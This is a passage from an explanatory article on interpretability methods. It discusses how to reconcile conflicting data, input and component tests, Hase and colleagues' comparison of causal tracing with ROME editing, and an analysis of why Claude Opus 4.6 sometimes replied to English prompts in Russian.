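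When only the input edit passes, the researcher can keep the claim that the rating mattered, but the combined explanation has failed. The data and component tests could both fail despite a correct explanation if the 300 reviews have near-copies elsewhere in the training set and the head has a backup, but that requires two separate substitutes. A single mistake could explain both failures if the researcher found the reviews by ranking the training data by the head's activity, because choosing the wrong head would also produce the wrong list. It is better to find the rating's route through the model first, which takes only patched runs, and then look for the data that shaped that route.

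### An order for the checks

A researcher who sees a conflict can explain it in many ways, and some of these explanations are much easier to abuse than others. It therefore makes sense to work through them in a fixed order:

1. Express all three results in the same output measure, on the same input.
2. Check that each test had enough seeds and controls to detect the predicted effect.
3. Look for off-distribution artifacts.
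4. Test for redundancy.
5. Revise the explanation.

Tests can appear to disagree only because they use different measures, since the same change can cause a large fall in margin but a negligible fall in probability. With a language model, the researcher should also check that the tests all scored the original response or all let the model write a new one.

Noise can make the tests disagree even when the explanation is right. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and their errors are independent, a true explanation will pass all three only 51% of the time. The removal test is usually the least precise. Suppose the margin varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8, and retraining lowers it by 0.5 on average, but the explanation predicted a drop of at least 1.2. With three models per arm, the 95% interval for the change in margin runs from −2.3 to 1.3, so the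 result is compatible with both the prediction and no effect. With 16 per arm and the same average, it runs from −1.1 to 0.1, which counts against the prediction.

The next step is to check for artifacts, which can make an edit or an ablation pass a test for the wrong reason. The researcher can do this by comparing several edits and replacement values, as in the earlier sections. Retraining also has side effects, but the retrained model at least receives an unaltered input and computes its own activity.

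Researchers should rule out artifacts before testing for redundancy. The redundancy test removes two or more causes together, and a large joint effect can look like redundancy when it is only damage from the removal.

Revision comes last because a researcher can always change an explanation to fit three known results. After the conflict in the opening example, the researcher could drop the claim about the 300 reviews and keep the claim that the rating acted through the head. The revised explanation is still a combined one, but it needs a new test of the link between the rating and the head.

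One reasonable objection to this order is that it ignores how long each check takes. Checking for artifacts may take a few seconds, while adding seeds may take weeks. A researcher can run the quick checks first, as long as they don't interpret a joint removal before dealing with noise and artifacts. Another reasonable objection is that every check is another chance to rescue a failed explanation. This is a real danger if the researcher checks only the tests that failed. The tests that passed need the same checks, since different measures, noise and artifacts can also produce false support.

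### Where a fact is found and where an edit works

A well-known conflict between two component-level methods shows how much results can depend on the question being tested. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared causal tracing with model editing in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Researchers use tracing to look for the layers that carry a fact during a run, and editing to change a layer's weights so that the model gives a different answer. Earlier researchers had used tracing to decide which layers to edit, assuming that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.

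For tracing, they added noise to the subject of a sentence and then restored the normal activity of five neighbouring MLP layers. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and 0.001 when noise obscures the name. Layers that brought the probability back to 0.462 would have a tracing effect of 0.5. For editing, they used ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP layer's weights to produce a chosen false answer. They measured its success as

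$$\frac{p^*-p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ and $p^*$ are the probabilities of the false answer before and after the edit. A score of 1 means that the edit raised the probability as far as possible.

The experiment covered 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the average editing score was 99%, although tracing placed many of the facts in other layers. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of editing it there was −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

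The last figure partly reflects ROME's high scores, which were above 96% at every layer tested except the final one and left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most useful when the editing task was made to resemble it, with noise on the subject and the true answer as the goal. Even then, ignoring the tracing result and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better.

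Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, and that this doesn't invalidate tracing. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do, so an edit in one layer can override information that the model normally gets from others. In later work on patching, Makelov and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which an edit activates a normally dormant pathway. Hase and colleagues tested short factual prompts in English on two models no larger than GPT-J, so the results could differ for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

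A successful weight edit shows that changing a component can change the answer, but not that the component produced the original answer. Hase and colleagues point out that such an experiment also doesn't show whether the same change would have worked elsewhere in the network. So if an edit at layer 6 corrects a prediction but a matched patch there has no effect, the patch is better evidence about what happened in the original run.

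### Majority vote, the largest effect and retraining

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they encountered disagreement between explanations in their daily work. These disagreements were between attribution methods rather than causal tests, but practitioners had no accepted way to resolve them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that practitioners have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust. Simple rules are attractive when such evidence is lacking.

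The data, input and component tests check different claims, so a majority vote among them can mislead. In the opening example, with a vote of two to one, we would accept the claim that the 300 reviews were necessary, even though the only test of that claim had failed. A majority vote works well when several tests check the same claim and make independent errors. If each of three such tests is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time, which is a good reason to repeat one test with several edits or replacement values.

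Agreement can also come from how a model was trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats disagreement between attribution methods as something developers can control during training. A model trained to reduce this disagreement may be easier to explain, but the methods' agreement is then partly a result of the training objective and can't serve as independent confirmation.

Trusting the largest effect makes sense when the interventions are comparable. If deleting the rating lowers the margin by 1.4, and deleting any other span of the same length lowers it by at most 0.3, the rating is the best candidate among those spans. Across levels, the size of an effect depends heavily on how the researcher intervened. The invented head in the ablation section had an effect of 3.0 under zero ablation and 0.48 under mean ablation, so it would rank above the rating with the first method and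 below it with the second. ROME's edits at layer 6 are also evidence against trusting the largest effect, because they had very large effects even on facts that tracing placed elsewhere.

The case for letting retraining settle the disagreement is stronger. It is the only one of the three tests that changes the training data, and the retrained model is a normal model reading a normal input. Retraining gave a clear result when Li and colleagues deleted the poisoned examples they had planted. It also directly measures whether cleaning a dataset will prevent an error in the next model, which a developer may want to know.

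However, retraining can't show what the existing model did. In the model with one weight, deleting half the examples had no effect, even though the output depended entirely on the weight. The same problem arises if a classifier retrained without the rated reviews learns to rely on the slow first hour instead.

It is safer to use each test to judge only the claim it addresses, and to use the cross-level tests to judge the links between claims. In the opening example, that means accepting for now that the rating and the head mattered, rejecting the claim that the label depended on the 300 reviews, and using the retrained model to find out what the original model learned from those reviews.

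### Language switching in Claude Opus 4.6

Researchers can form a plausible combined explanation before they have tested all its parts, as happened when Anthropic investigated one of its own models. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) reports that earlier versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, a distressed user wrote that they were drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

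Anthropic examined the model's activity with an activation oracle, a version of the model fine-tuned to describe activations in words. The oracle's description mentioned Russian at the word "next", well before "vodka". At "sitting", it described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. A sparse-autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote in it. For this case, the system card reports no intervention and proposes no cause in the training data.

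Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated the case further in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a text description and then tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Its descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty fine-tuning examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found training data of this kind.

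| Level | Proposed cause | Evidence | Intervention reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Translated prompts paired with untranslated responses | The researchers predicted such examples and then found them | None |
| Input | Subtle cues that the user was not a native English speaker | Descriptions mentioned Russian before "vodka" | Replacing "vodka" with "champagne", after which the model still replied in Russian |
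| Component | An internal representation of the user's supposed language | Text descriptions and a sparse-autoencoder feature | None |

The only reported intervention is therefore an input edit, and it tested a cause that the researchers already doubted. The result is evidence against the idea that the model needed the word "vodka" to reply in Russian, but it doesn't show which earlier words mattered. The only reported measure is the language of the reply, so "vodka" could still have made a Russian reply more likely without being necessary.

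The evidence for the training-data cause is stronger than an ordinary search for matching text would provide, because the researchers predicted an unusual kind of error before finding it. But they did not report how the model behaved after retraining without those examples. The reported evidence therefore supports the more cautious wording of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who say that the data "corroborated" their hypothesis. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, makes the stronger claim that they found training data "that caused this".

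Several findings support the component claim, but all are correlational. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the descriptions weren't mentioning languages at random. *SASFT*, a study of unexpected language switching in language models, found that features for the new language were excessively active when a model switched. This makes a similar mechanism plausible in Opus 4.6, but an active feature does not necessarily cause the response.

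In another case from the system card, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional company from published research, when it saw a prompt in the format used in that research. Anthropic found that the final version no longer did so on the same prompt, but the activation oracle's descriptions still referred to the company. Information can therefore be readable in a model's activations without appearing in its output.

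The descriptions can also be wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study of autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, started one autoencoder with entirely implausible statements. That autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as accurately as one that started with plausible statements, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a description is true. In the Russian case, the separate sparse-autoencoder feature makes it less likely that the description is completely invented.

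Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already used a method in another experiment that could test the component claim. A prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions rewarded even ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector. Changing "Russian" to "English" in the same way could show whether that representation affected the language of the reply. Changing "Russian" to "Spanish" would be a useful control, because the explanation predicts a reply in Spanish rather than a general disruption.

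To test the input claim, the researchers could rewrite the opening in idiomatic English and compare the effect with that of a paraphrase that still reads like a translation. To test the training-data claim, they could repeat fine-tuning twice, once without the faulty examples and once without an equal number of correctly matched foreign-language examples. In both tests, they could measure the log-odds of the reply starting in Russian rather than English.

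Retraining could also show what the original model learned from the faulty examples. It may have learned to guess a user's first language from traces of translation, or it may already have made such guesses and learned to reply in the guessed language. If the Russia feature still became active at "next" after retraining but the reply was in English, the original model probably learned from the examples to act on the guess. If the feature stayed inactive, the original model probably learned from the examples to make the guess.
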